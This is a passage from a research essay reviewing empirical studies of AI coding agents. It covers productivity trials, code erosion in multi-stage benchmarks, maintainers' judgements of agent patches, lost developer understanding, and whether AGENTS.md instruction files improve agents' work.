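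The study's 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about ten years old and over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

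Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found some evidence for five, including one they called implicit repository context. Developers told them that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. One said that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model couldn't infer without information about the data the code would handle. The developer found this context very hard to give to the model.

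But the developer had just explained the case to the researchers in a few sentences. Any one such fact is easy to write down. The difficulty is presumably that a ten-year-old project has so many of them, and that a developer remembers the relevant one only when looking at the line of code it concerns.

The trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from missing context. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of the causes speculative, and several of the causes overlap. For example, the AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, possibly because it lacked their knowledge, or just because they were already fast. The developers' own knowledge was also incomplete, as one of them learned from the AI about a test helper function already in the project.

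METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the data. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the keenest users stayed away. Those who took part left out some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

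The results have moved towards a speedup, but they are uncertain. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate is 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates because some developers and tasks were missing from the sample.

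Neither estimate measures whether the tools now cope better with undocumented context. A tool can save time overall and still put edits in the wrong place, as long as its user notices and corrects them quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) later avoided the problem of people picking their own tasks by having every participant speed up the same program, using one of two AI models. But the first trial was relevant to Naur because its participants had years of experience with their own projects, and a shared task removes that experience.

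## What happens to a program that agents keep changing?

Naur thought that people who lack a program's theory can ruin the program through a series of changes that each work, as happened to the compiler in his first case. A benchmark that stops after one change cannot test this prediction.

Suppose one agent adds vaccination mornings to the clinics' booking program as long holds, and another adds them with a special marker that every search for free time must check. Patients cannot book a reserved morning in either version, so both pass the same tests. A month later, the clinics ask to let patients book a reserved morning if nobody has planned a vaccination session by Thursday evening. Holds already expire, so the hold version only needs a later expiry time. In the marker version, somebody has to write a second expiry mechanism and make sure every search respects it.

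More tests would not have revealed the difference between the two versions, because tests check what a program does, and both versions did the same things until the new request arrived. The difference shows when somebody extends the code again or when a person who knows the program well reads it, and researchers have now tried both.

### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs in stages called checkpoints, 196 in all. One program searches source code. At the first checkpoint, it only has to find text patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. The agent starts each checkpoint with the new specification and its own code from the previous one, but without the earlier conversation.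 It never sees the tests and isn't told what will come next. If the agent's code assumes throughout that every file is in Python, the agent has to undo that assumption at the second checkpoint.

None of the 15 models passed every test in a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. On the current checkpoint's tests alone, GPT-5.5 succeeded 28.1% of the time.

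Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines of code in the function. CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through it and rises by one with each decision, such as an `if`. Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

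Suppose the booking program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 16, and ten functions of 9 lines, each with a CC of 2. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. Each small function has a mass of 2 × √9 = 6, so the ten together have a mass of 60. Erosion is then 160/220, or about 0.73.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, because the agent wrote a separate pair of near-identical branches for each of seven command-line options.

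For comparison, the researchers sampled up to 30 changes from each of 473 open-source Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. The human code averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human repositories, but it rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code.

This comparison is rough because people and agents built different programs, and a checkpoint involves a different amount of work than the step between two sampled changes. The list of wasteful patterns also came partly from agent-written code, which biases the verbosity score against agents.

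A bigger problem is that cleaner code didn't help the agents. When the researchers told three models to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell by 34% to 58%. If erosion were the main reason later checkpoints are hard, these agents should have passed more of them, but their average pass rate was 2.4 percentage points lower. The extra instructions may have hidden a benefit of cleaner code by distracting the agents from getting the program right. Still, the study doesn't show whether the mess it measures is what makes a program hard to extend.

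Newer models do only a little better. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is a leaderboard run by a company that helps fund the benchmark. These are the results for some of the models on it, using each model's run with the most checkpoints fully passed:

| Model | All tests passed | Current checkpoint's tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
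| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human repositories | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is no wordier than the average human repository, but it is much more eroded, and Astra falls short at five out of six checkpoints.

### Is agent-written code harder to build on?

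Agents may also do worse at later checkpoints just because those are harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories and had an agent make the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. The task, the model and the tests stayed the same, so a consistent difference must come from the inherited code.

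Five coding systems, each running on two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own work than when building on the developers', and all ten combinations of system and model showed a drop. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

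Most of what looks like Naur's decay here came from earlier tasks that the agent had simply failed. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's earlier work was already failing tests when the next task began, because the agent had produced no usable change or one that didn't do what the tests required. Agents that inherited such failures almost never repaired them, and only 1.9% of these tasks ended with every test passing.

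Nobody had asked the agents to repair anything, but asking may not be enough. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 tasks whose requirements changed during the work, and told them about their failures. The strongest of 12 models completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all models, agents fixed only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrective revisions.

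In the remaining 32% of Pan's pairs, the agent's earlier changes passed all their tests, so these pairs are the fairest trial of Naur's prediction. Agents starting from their own code completed 56.6% of the next tasks with all tests still passing, compared with 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. After Pan and colleagues removed the few tasks that an earlier change had already solved or that they couldn't check, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agents' own code (confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). They found no sign that correct agent-written code is harder for an agent to extend.

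This is good evidence against rapid decay. But Naur's compiler lost its structure over about ten years, and these sequences contain at most two earlier changes. The changes and most of the repositories were also small. The developers' versions of the changes had a median of 17 changed lines. The next programmer was always an agent, which may cope with code that would exhaust a person.

One of their case studies shows an effect that might accumulate over a longer period. The task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has a function the library used. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places the task exercised. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developer's version but failed when it started from its own.

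### What maintainers would accept

A person who knows a program can judge a change without waiting for the next one, as group A did with group B's proposals. METR had people with this knowledge review patches from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source projects and succeed if their fixes pass automated tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by AI. The researchers also included patches written by people as a baseline, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

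METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, after adjusting for how much maintainers' decisions vary. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) METR does not call this a fundamental limit, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

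Only some of these rejections support Naur's argument. daily.dev's summary of *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the core function among the reasons. Better tests would have caught the patches that fail at their main job. Naur was concerned with patches that work but don't fit the program's design, which would mostly fall under code quality.

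Companies that sell or test coding tools have since built benchmarks around maintainers' standards. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution scores zero if it has a flaw that would make a maintainer reject it in review. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* report a "tasteful solve rate" on senior-level tasks of 39.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Both rates combine correctness with taste, so they don't show how often an agent wrote working code that a senior developer would still dislike.

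### Debt in code, people and documents

In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to a debt. A team that ships it saves time at first, but each later change takes longer. Storey adds cognitive debt and intent debt to this technical debt. Cognitive debt is the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to change the software safely. Intent debt consists of written goals, constraints and reasons that are missing or out of date.

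In the booking program, the scattered checks for vaccination mornings would be technical debt. The team would have cognitive debt if nobody on it could say which parts of the program depend on holds. The missing sentence about disputed cancellation charges is intent debt.

Storey saw the effects while teaching an entrepreneurship course where student teams quickly built software products over a semester. In the eighth week, one team could hardly make progress because simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

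In Naur's terms, this program had died even though nobody had left the team. But this is one anecdote, and the code may also have been messy. Student projects stalled before AI too, so we can't tell from this story alone how much the tools contributed.

Storey's explanation is that writing code by hand, even badly, forces people to form some idea of how it works, whereas accepting generated code doesn't. She expects AI to reduce technical debt through automated refactoring and testing while the other two debts grow. The erosion in SlopCodeBench gives reason to doubt that technical debt will shrink by itself, at least when agents work unsupervised.

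Teams may also fail to notice what they have lost. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. They found that it makes people more confident even when the AI is wrong. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts, mostly by practitioners, and finds the same worry that the debt builds up unseen behind working code and passing tests. These accounts show that the concern is common, but they don't measure how much understanding anyone lost.

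### How well do people know code they did not write?

Experiments can measure that, at least on a small scale. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short Java tasks. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted faults, such as a plus changed to a minus, in both of the participant's programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, and had not known beforehand that they would be asked to.

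| | Self-written | Written with the chat | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found faults credited to memory of the code | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Estimated seconds per fault | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Participants finished the search for faults 20% faster in code they had written themselves than in code from the chat, and found 11% more of the faults. Oertel and colleagues tested these two differences only in combination, as the number of seconds spent per fault found, adjusted for experience, skill and task order. It was 21.7% lower for self-written code, a result that is only just significant (p = 0.043), with a confidence interval from about 1% to 38%. The difference between chat-assisted and unseen code was much larger and clearer. So people who prompt for code and check it learn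 a good deal about it, though less than if they had written it.

The chat also saved time overall. Participants needed about 14 and a half minutes to write a program with it and nearly 25 without it. When they later searched the programs written with the chat for faults, they took half a minute longer and missed a few more. But each program was a single short method, which anyone can reread quickly. Much of the advantage of self-written code came from remembering it, and spotting a wrong operator takes less understanding than deciding how to extend a design. The experiment can't show what happens after months of work on a large system.

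In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues also found that participants took longer per fault if more of their final code came straight from the chat, or if they had pasted more of the task description into the chat. Participants who did both took longer than those who did only one.

The chat ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, and participants had to ask for code and insert it themselves. A coding agent writes and inserts code without them. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. The questions about purpose are close to Naur's test of whether someone can explain and justify each part of a program.

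In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers worked with a Python library that was new to them. Those who had AI assistance did worse on a quiz afterwards, particularly if they let the AI write the code.

Some experiments found no clear loss of understanding. Alakmeh and others compared 21 people working with and without AI and found no major difference in comprehension overall. However, participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain their work or apply it elsewhere. Qiao and others gave 15 people tasks in an existing program and found that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but not their understanding. Those who checked its output often understood the code better. With so few participants, either study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Across the experiments, people who handed over more of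 the work tended to learn less, though this may be partly because people who care less about understanding hand over more.

### Who keeps the documents true?

Storey thinks technical debt is probably the easiest of the three to manage, partly because people can see it in the code. Reducing intent debt means writing down the missing reasons, and she points out that developers who don't understand what a system is for can't write its specifications or record its decisions. The same applies to an instruction file. If the team no longer knows why holds exist, it can't explain to an agent when to use them or judge whether an old rule about them still applies.

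A program's written explanations can become outdated within a day, even when its developer studies the problem. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes a tool she built to guide people through a program's goals, decisions and code. One evening, with AI assistance, she made more than 20 changes to the tool itself for a course and recorded none of them. The next day she ran an agent skill that compares recent changes with the existing explanations. The first item it listed was her decision to give each student team a separate site and database, which contradicted a decision record still marked as accepted. She writes that a colleague who joined that day would have found the opposite of what the code did in the project's map.

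The agent found the contradiction, but it couldn't have determined on its own whether the code was right and the record out of date, or the other way round. Storey knew that the separate databases were a stopgap to save time, and she recorded that some days later.

Suppose an agent working on the clinics' booking program finds code that deletes cancelled appointments after two years, although the instruction file says never to delete them. Somebody may have decided that the clinics shouldn't keep patients' data for longer than that, or an earlier agent may have ignored the rule. A team that has the theory can quickly tell which happened, but a team without it has to guess. If that team changes the file to match the code, later agents will treat a possible mistake as policy.

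Agents make this harder because they change code faster than people document it. They can also update the documents to match the code, but a team that leaves this to them loses one of its few remaining chances to think about the reasons behind the code. Storey warns against generating explanations that nobody on the team has had to understand, because the documents then look fine while the cognitive debt grows.

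One reply is that no team ever understood all of its software. Developers have always used libraries they hadn't read and copied code they couldn't fully explain. Storey accepts this, and so do Tavantzis and colleagues, who argue that a gap in one person's knowledge is harmless if a teammate can fill it when necessary. On this view, a team needs to understand enough for the work ahead and know whom to ask.

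Developers can sometimes ask an agent about a program, and six of Oertel's participants said they use language models to help them understand code. Storey also suggests having an agent rewrite a feature with different tests or new design elements, which may help the team rebuild its understanding. This resembles Naur's advice to rewrite a dead program, which is much less work with agents.

An agent still can't supply reasons that nobody saved, and the team has to realise that it needs to ask. Storey's students didn't realise this until work on their program had almost stopped.

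In Storey's own tool, the agent therefore looks for stale or missing explanations and asks about them, and by default people write the answers. She thinks the effort of writing builds the understanding. After six months of use, her only evidence is still her own experience. She plans to compare explanations written by people, by AI and by both together, including how writing them affects the author.

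## Do instruction files improve an agent's work?

Storey wants people to write explanations partly because they learn something by writing them. Developers usually write instruction files to get better work from an agent right away. Researchers have counted what these files contain, and a few have run agents with and without them.

### What developers put in the files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects, written for Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot. Two people read a random sample of 332 files and sorted their contents into 16 categories, and a third settled the disagreements. The files are fairly short, with a median of about 340 words for Codex, 490 for Claude Code and 540 for Copilot. These are ten of the categories:

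| Subject | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Running and writing tests | 75.9% |
| How to write the code, including style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Workflow, such as the use of version control | 65.1% |
| Commands for building and running | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| Debugging and error handling | 25.3% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| Planning and management of the project | 5.4% |

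By this measure, the sample file for the clinics' booking program, with its commands and conventions, is quite ordinary.

None of the 16 categories is for reasons or priorities, though the files may still contain some. If a developer adds a brief explanation to a style rule, the whole rule still counts as a detail of how to write the code. The closest category to priorities is project management, where one file tells agents to consult a folder of planned improvements to understand what matters next. Few files contain anything like this.

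In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of 10,000 popular and mature projects had an instruction file at the time. They grouped the main headings in 155 AGENTS.md files by topic. Conventions were the most common (50 headings), followed by contribution guidelines (48), architecture (47) and build commands (40). Another 32 headings covered goals and purposes, but those sections mostly summarise what the project does rather than which trade-offs its developers would make.

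Mohsenimofidi and colleagues also read the 50 sections on conventions closely and found five styles of writing. A sentence may describe a convention, prescribe an action, prohibit one, attach a condition to one, or explain the reason for a rule, as in "Avoid hard-coded waits to prevent timing issues in CI environments" (CI is the automatic testing of each change). The clinics' rule against deleting appointments is a prohibition, and adding the missing clause about disputed charges would make it an explanation. They say that some projects include such explanations, but they don't count how many.

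### Success with and without a file

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents solve real tasks. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, first used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects has an instruction file written by its developers, so they built a second benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects that have one.

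Four agents attempted each task once under each of these conditions:

- There was no instruction file.
- The agent had a file that a model had written after examining the repository, using the command that the agent's vendor recommends for this.
- The agent had the project developers' own file. This was possible only for the 138 newer tasks.

An agent solved a task if its code passed every test. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

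| | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite, machine-written file | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| 138 newer tasks, no file | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| 138 newer tasks, machine-written file | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
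| 138 newer tasks, developers' file | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about three tasks out of 138 per agent. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Most of the gain came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest of the four models, while Claude Code did slightly worse with the file. Machine-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by about 2 points on the newer tasks, but neither drop was statistically significant.

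Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2026, that instruction files tend to reduce success. They now conclude only that the files don't improve it, which is all that these numbers support.

The effect on cost was much clearer. Machine-written files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the newer tasks. Developers' files raised it by about 19% on average, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2. (The paper's text gives 19% as the maximum, but its table shows GPT-5.2's cost rising from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.) The agents took two to four more steps per task when they had a file, and GPT-5.2 also generated more reasoning text before acting.

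### Maps that agents did not need

Vendors often recommend including an overview of the repository. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had one, as did nearly all of the machine-written files, except those by GPT-5.1 mini. An overview should help an agent find the right part of the code sooner. To check this, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the developers had changed in their own solution.

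The instruction files did not meaningfully reduce this number for any agent. They increased it for GPT-5.1 mini, because the model ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the software had already put the text in its input.

Another experiment suggests why machine-written files helped so little. After a model had written the instruction files, the researchers deleted all other documentation from the 12 projects, including example code. Machine-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own. So these files contained useful information, but an agent could normally find it elsewhere in the repository.

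This is a particular problem for the sections on architecture that two thirds of files contain. If such a section describes where things are, an agent can get the same information by searching the code, which is always up to date. A section on decisions that can't be seen in the code, such as the alternatives the team rejected, would not be redundant. The experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of information. When the researchers removed the overviews from machine-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again, its success rate on the newer tasks fell from 68.1% to 62.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.15). Its success rate on SWE-bench Lite hardly changed.

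Using files written by stronger models made no consistent difference either. With these files, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder did about 2% better on SWE-bench Lite and about 3% worse on the newer tasks. File length had no clear relationship with success.

### What the experiment could not measure

Suppose the clinics want staff to be able to cancel an appointment from the calendar view. An agent that has never seen the rule about deletion may well remove the appointment's row from the database. The instruction file would prevent this, but that success probably wouldn't show up in the results of an experiment like this one, for either of two reasons.

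The task description may already contain the rule. Many of the 138 tasks came from projects whose developers describe their changes only briefly, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each description under fixed headings. They let the model see the developers' solution but told it not to reveal the solution. For a new feature, the model had to specify the inputs, outputs, side effects, error handling and exact wording of any message. Such a description would presumably state that a cancelled appointment stays in the database, so the agent would not need the instruction file to learn this.

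If the description doesn't mention the rule, the tests may not check it. A model also wrote most of the tests, which had to accept any implementation that does what the description says. The researchers loosened 25 sets of tests by hand because they were too specific. Accepting any such implementation is fair to the agents, but it means that a patch gets the same score as an extension of the design, as in other benchmarks that rely on tests.

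The SWE-bench Lite tasks kept their original, vaguer task descriptions, but the agents working on them had only machine-written instruction files, which can't supply reasons that nobody recorded. So the experiment never combined a vague request with a file in which developers had written down what they knew.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting the task descriptions. On SWE-bench tasks without an instruction file, GPT-5.2 solved 57.0% with the original descriptions and 70.8% with rewritten ones, and Qwen3-30B-Coder went from 30.3% to 46.9%. Those gains are about six times the average gain from the developers' instruction files. The comparison favors the rewritten descriptions because their author had seen the solution, although the researchers found no leaks in the tenth of the 138 newer descriptions that they inspected. The results still suggest that agents can make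 good use of text about what somebody wants from a specific task. An instruction file is the same for every task, and most of it is irrelevant to any given one.

The study also covers only Python, which models know well from training. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that developers' files might help more with an obscure language or set of tools.

### A smaller experiment with real descriptions

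Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, left the developers' descriptions unchanged and used the tests the developers had written for each change. The experiment covers 17 tasks from three Python projects: a package manager, a toolkit for Google's Firebase service and a compiler called opshin. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 of the tasks, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted all 17. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 288 runs.

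The agents had either no instruction file, the project's AGENTS.md in their input throughout, or a small wiki where they could look up topics. For two of the projects, the wiki was much longer than AGENTS.md, so the wiki condition changed both what information was available and how the agents received it.

Claude Code passed 24 of its 45 runs without a file, 25 with the file and 25 with the wiki. Codex passed 30, 29 and 27 of its 51. Most tasks were either easy enough that an agent always passed or so hard that it never did, which left few on which a file could have made a difference. Khatri is open about this limit. Even if a file raised success by 30 percentage points, an experiment of this size would detect it only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The result is compatible with that of Gloaguen and colleagues, but adds little weight to it. (Khatri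 describes their study as one of Claude agents, although three of its four models were from other companies.)

Khatri then looked at the runs that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked implementation skill, not facts about the project. Two of the four examples don't fit this conclusion very well. In the Firebase toolkit, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a request had failed. Khatri counts this as a poor choice of pattern. For the compiler, an agent incorrectly wired up a check on certain arguments, and Khatri describes the gap as one of "exact behavioral specification". A developer could have stated either requirement in a sentence. The existing instruction files didn't contain those sentences, and in repeated runs, adding the files never turned either failure into a pass. This is evidence about what developers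 had thought to write, and Khatri accepts that a file written with the task in mind might do better.

### When the file is all there is

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, asked which kinds of content are most useful. They chose five: an overview, descriptions of the functions, implementation details, tests, and steps for reconstructing the program. For each of the 31 combinations of one or more kinds, an agent examined a small Python library and wrote an AGENTS.md with only that content. A new session then had to rebuild the library from that file alone, and the researchers ran the library's original tests on the result.

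With five libraries and two models, this came to 310 rebuilds. None of the rebuilds by Gemma 4, a model small enough to run locally, passed all the tests. Of GPT-5.4's rebuilds, 98% compiled, but 13% passed all the tests and about half passed some of them.

For GPT-5.4, the share of complete passes varied with the contents of the file:

| The file included | Rebuilds that passed every test |
|---|---|
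| Reconstruction steps | 16.25% |
| Tests | 12.5% |
| Function descriptions | 11.25% |
| An overview | 7.5% |
| Implementation details | 6.25% |

Each kind of content appears in 80 of the model's rebuilds, so the top and bottom rows differ by only eight libraries (13 against 5). The agents attempted each rebuild once, and the files sometimes included material from a category they were supposed to leave out. One can't conclude much from the ranking, but the highest rates came from files with one, two or three kinds of content rather than more.

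An instruction file in this experiment also does a different job from usual. The agent has no repository to read, so the file is effectively a specification and has to contain everything the agent needs. When someone maintains a program, the agent already has the code, so the file is useful only for what the code leaves out. Polandra and colleagues mention that files can hinder agents, which is closer to the first version of the ETH Zurich paper than to the current one, but their experiment has no condition without a file, so it doesn't show whether a file is better than none.

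### Savings and extra costs

Some agents worked faster with an instruction file. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the median time to finish a task fell from 99 seconds to 70 when the agent had an AGENTS.md, and the average time fell by about a fifth. The agents also produced 20% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on average. The median token count fell by only 17%, so a few very long runs account for part of the saving.

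These figures alone don't show whether the faster work was as good, and they may not mean a lower bill. Most of an agent's cost comes from the tokens it reads, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). The savings on those tokens were smaller, at about 10% on average and nothing at the median. The same study found that the most expensive run of a task typically costs twice as much as the cheapest, so anyone who tries an instruction file on a handful of tasks could see a large saving or increase that has nothing to do with the file.

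Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs across more than 400 tasks, so the two studies seem to contradict each other. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) calls the results of controlled studies mixed. Khatri suspects that the differences come from the mechanics of putting a file into the prompt. That could explain why an agent reads more tokens, but it could hardly explain why an agent finishes sooner.

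A more likely explanation is that the cost depends on the instructions in the files. Gloaguen and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time from the machine-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the testing instructions made tasks 21% cheaper on the newer benchmark and 16% cheaper on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. Those instructions had led the model to run tests, which added to the cost.

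In Khatri's experiment, one file had the opposite effect. The AGENTS.md for opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code started the full suite 3.7 times per run on average. With the file in its input, it did so 2.4 times, and with the wiki, 1.7 times. The time per run fell by about a quarter, from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this pattern afterwards in four or five tasks, one of which went the other way, and Codex's times didn't change. But it fits the other result, since in both cases the agent more or less followed the file's guidance on tests, and the amount of work it did changed accordingly.

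### Actions that can be named

The best evidence that agents follow these files comes from the tools they use. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. Part of the difference may exist because projects that mention a tool are also the ones set up to use it, but agents also used the mentioned tools more with the file than without it on the same tasks. Ignored instructions therefore can't explain why the files didn't raise success rates.

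A developer can get agents to use uv with one line of instructions, and may value that even if the agent would have passed the tests some other way. Instructions about conventions are useful for similar reasons. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues followed two projects that introduced a rule to indent code by four spaces. In one, the share of relevant lines added by Claude Code that broke the rule fell from 61% before it was introduced to 11% afterwards. In the other, which used GitHub Copilot, the share fell from 20% to 8%. These are only two projects, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the model or an automatic formatter. Even with the rule, the agent in the second project added more than 5,000 lines with the wrong indentation.

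An instruction file's layout seems to matter less than its content. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* cites a study by McMillan (2026) in which agents followed instructions about equally well whatever the layout.

Following an instruction file can harm an agent's work when the file is wrong. An agent may trust an outdated file over the code, as the title of *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) indicates. Instruction files can easily become outdated. Half of the 155 files that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined had never changed after they were created. When developers do maintain a file, they mainly add to it. In a sample of 100 later changes, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found new instructions in 66 and deletions in at most 19.

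Using uv, indenting by four spaces and not starting the slow tests are actions that a developer can name in advance. The agent can recognise when they apply without any sense of the program's design, and a researcher can count them automatically. Nobody in these studies tried to count whether agents followed other kinds of instruction, so one should be cautious about concluding that files work only for this kind. The clinics' file also contains the rule that new ways of reserving time belong in `holds.py`. To find out whether agents follow it, somebody would have to give them requests like the vaccination mornings, including some that are reservations in the team's sense and some that only look like reservations, and then ask the team which changes it would have made the same way.

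## Which goals can an instruction file or a specification carry?

An agent can follow the instruction "Install packages with uv" without knowing anything about the clinics, but the rule about `holds.py` depends on what the team counts as reserving time. Goals therefore differ in how much the reader must add to the text:

| Kind of goal | Example | What the reader must supply | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
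| Named action | "Install packages with uv" | Recognising an obvious occasion | Search the session's record for the action |
| Checkable result | "A search for free time takes at most 200 milliseconds" | A way to achieve the result | Run a program that answers pass or fail |
| Reason or priority | "Patients dispute late-cancellation charges months later" | The consequences for the case at hand | Try a case the author hadn't thought of, then ask the author |
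| Judgement | "Keep it simple" | The theory of the program | Have two competent strangers apply it to the same change |

### Named actions

Agents mostly do what a file names, as the figures for uv showed. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, where the instruction contradicts the existing code. They built a small web application for managing tasks and projects and asked agents to extend it. Each assignment allowed two implementations that pass the same tests. For example, the program could return a task's identifier as the number `1` or as the text `"1"`. The main experiments covered six such pairs and four models.

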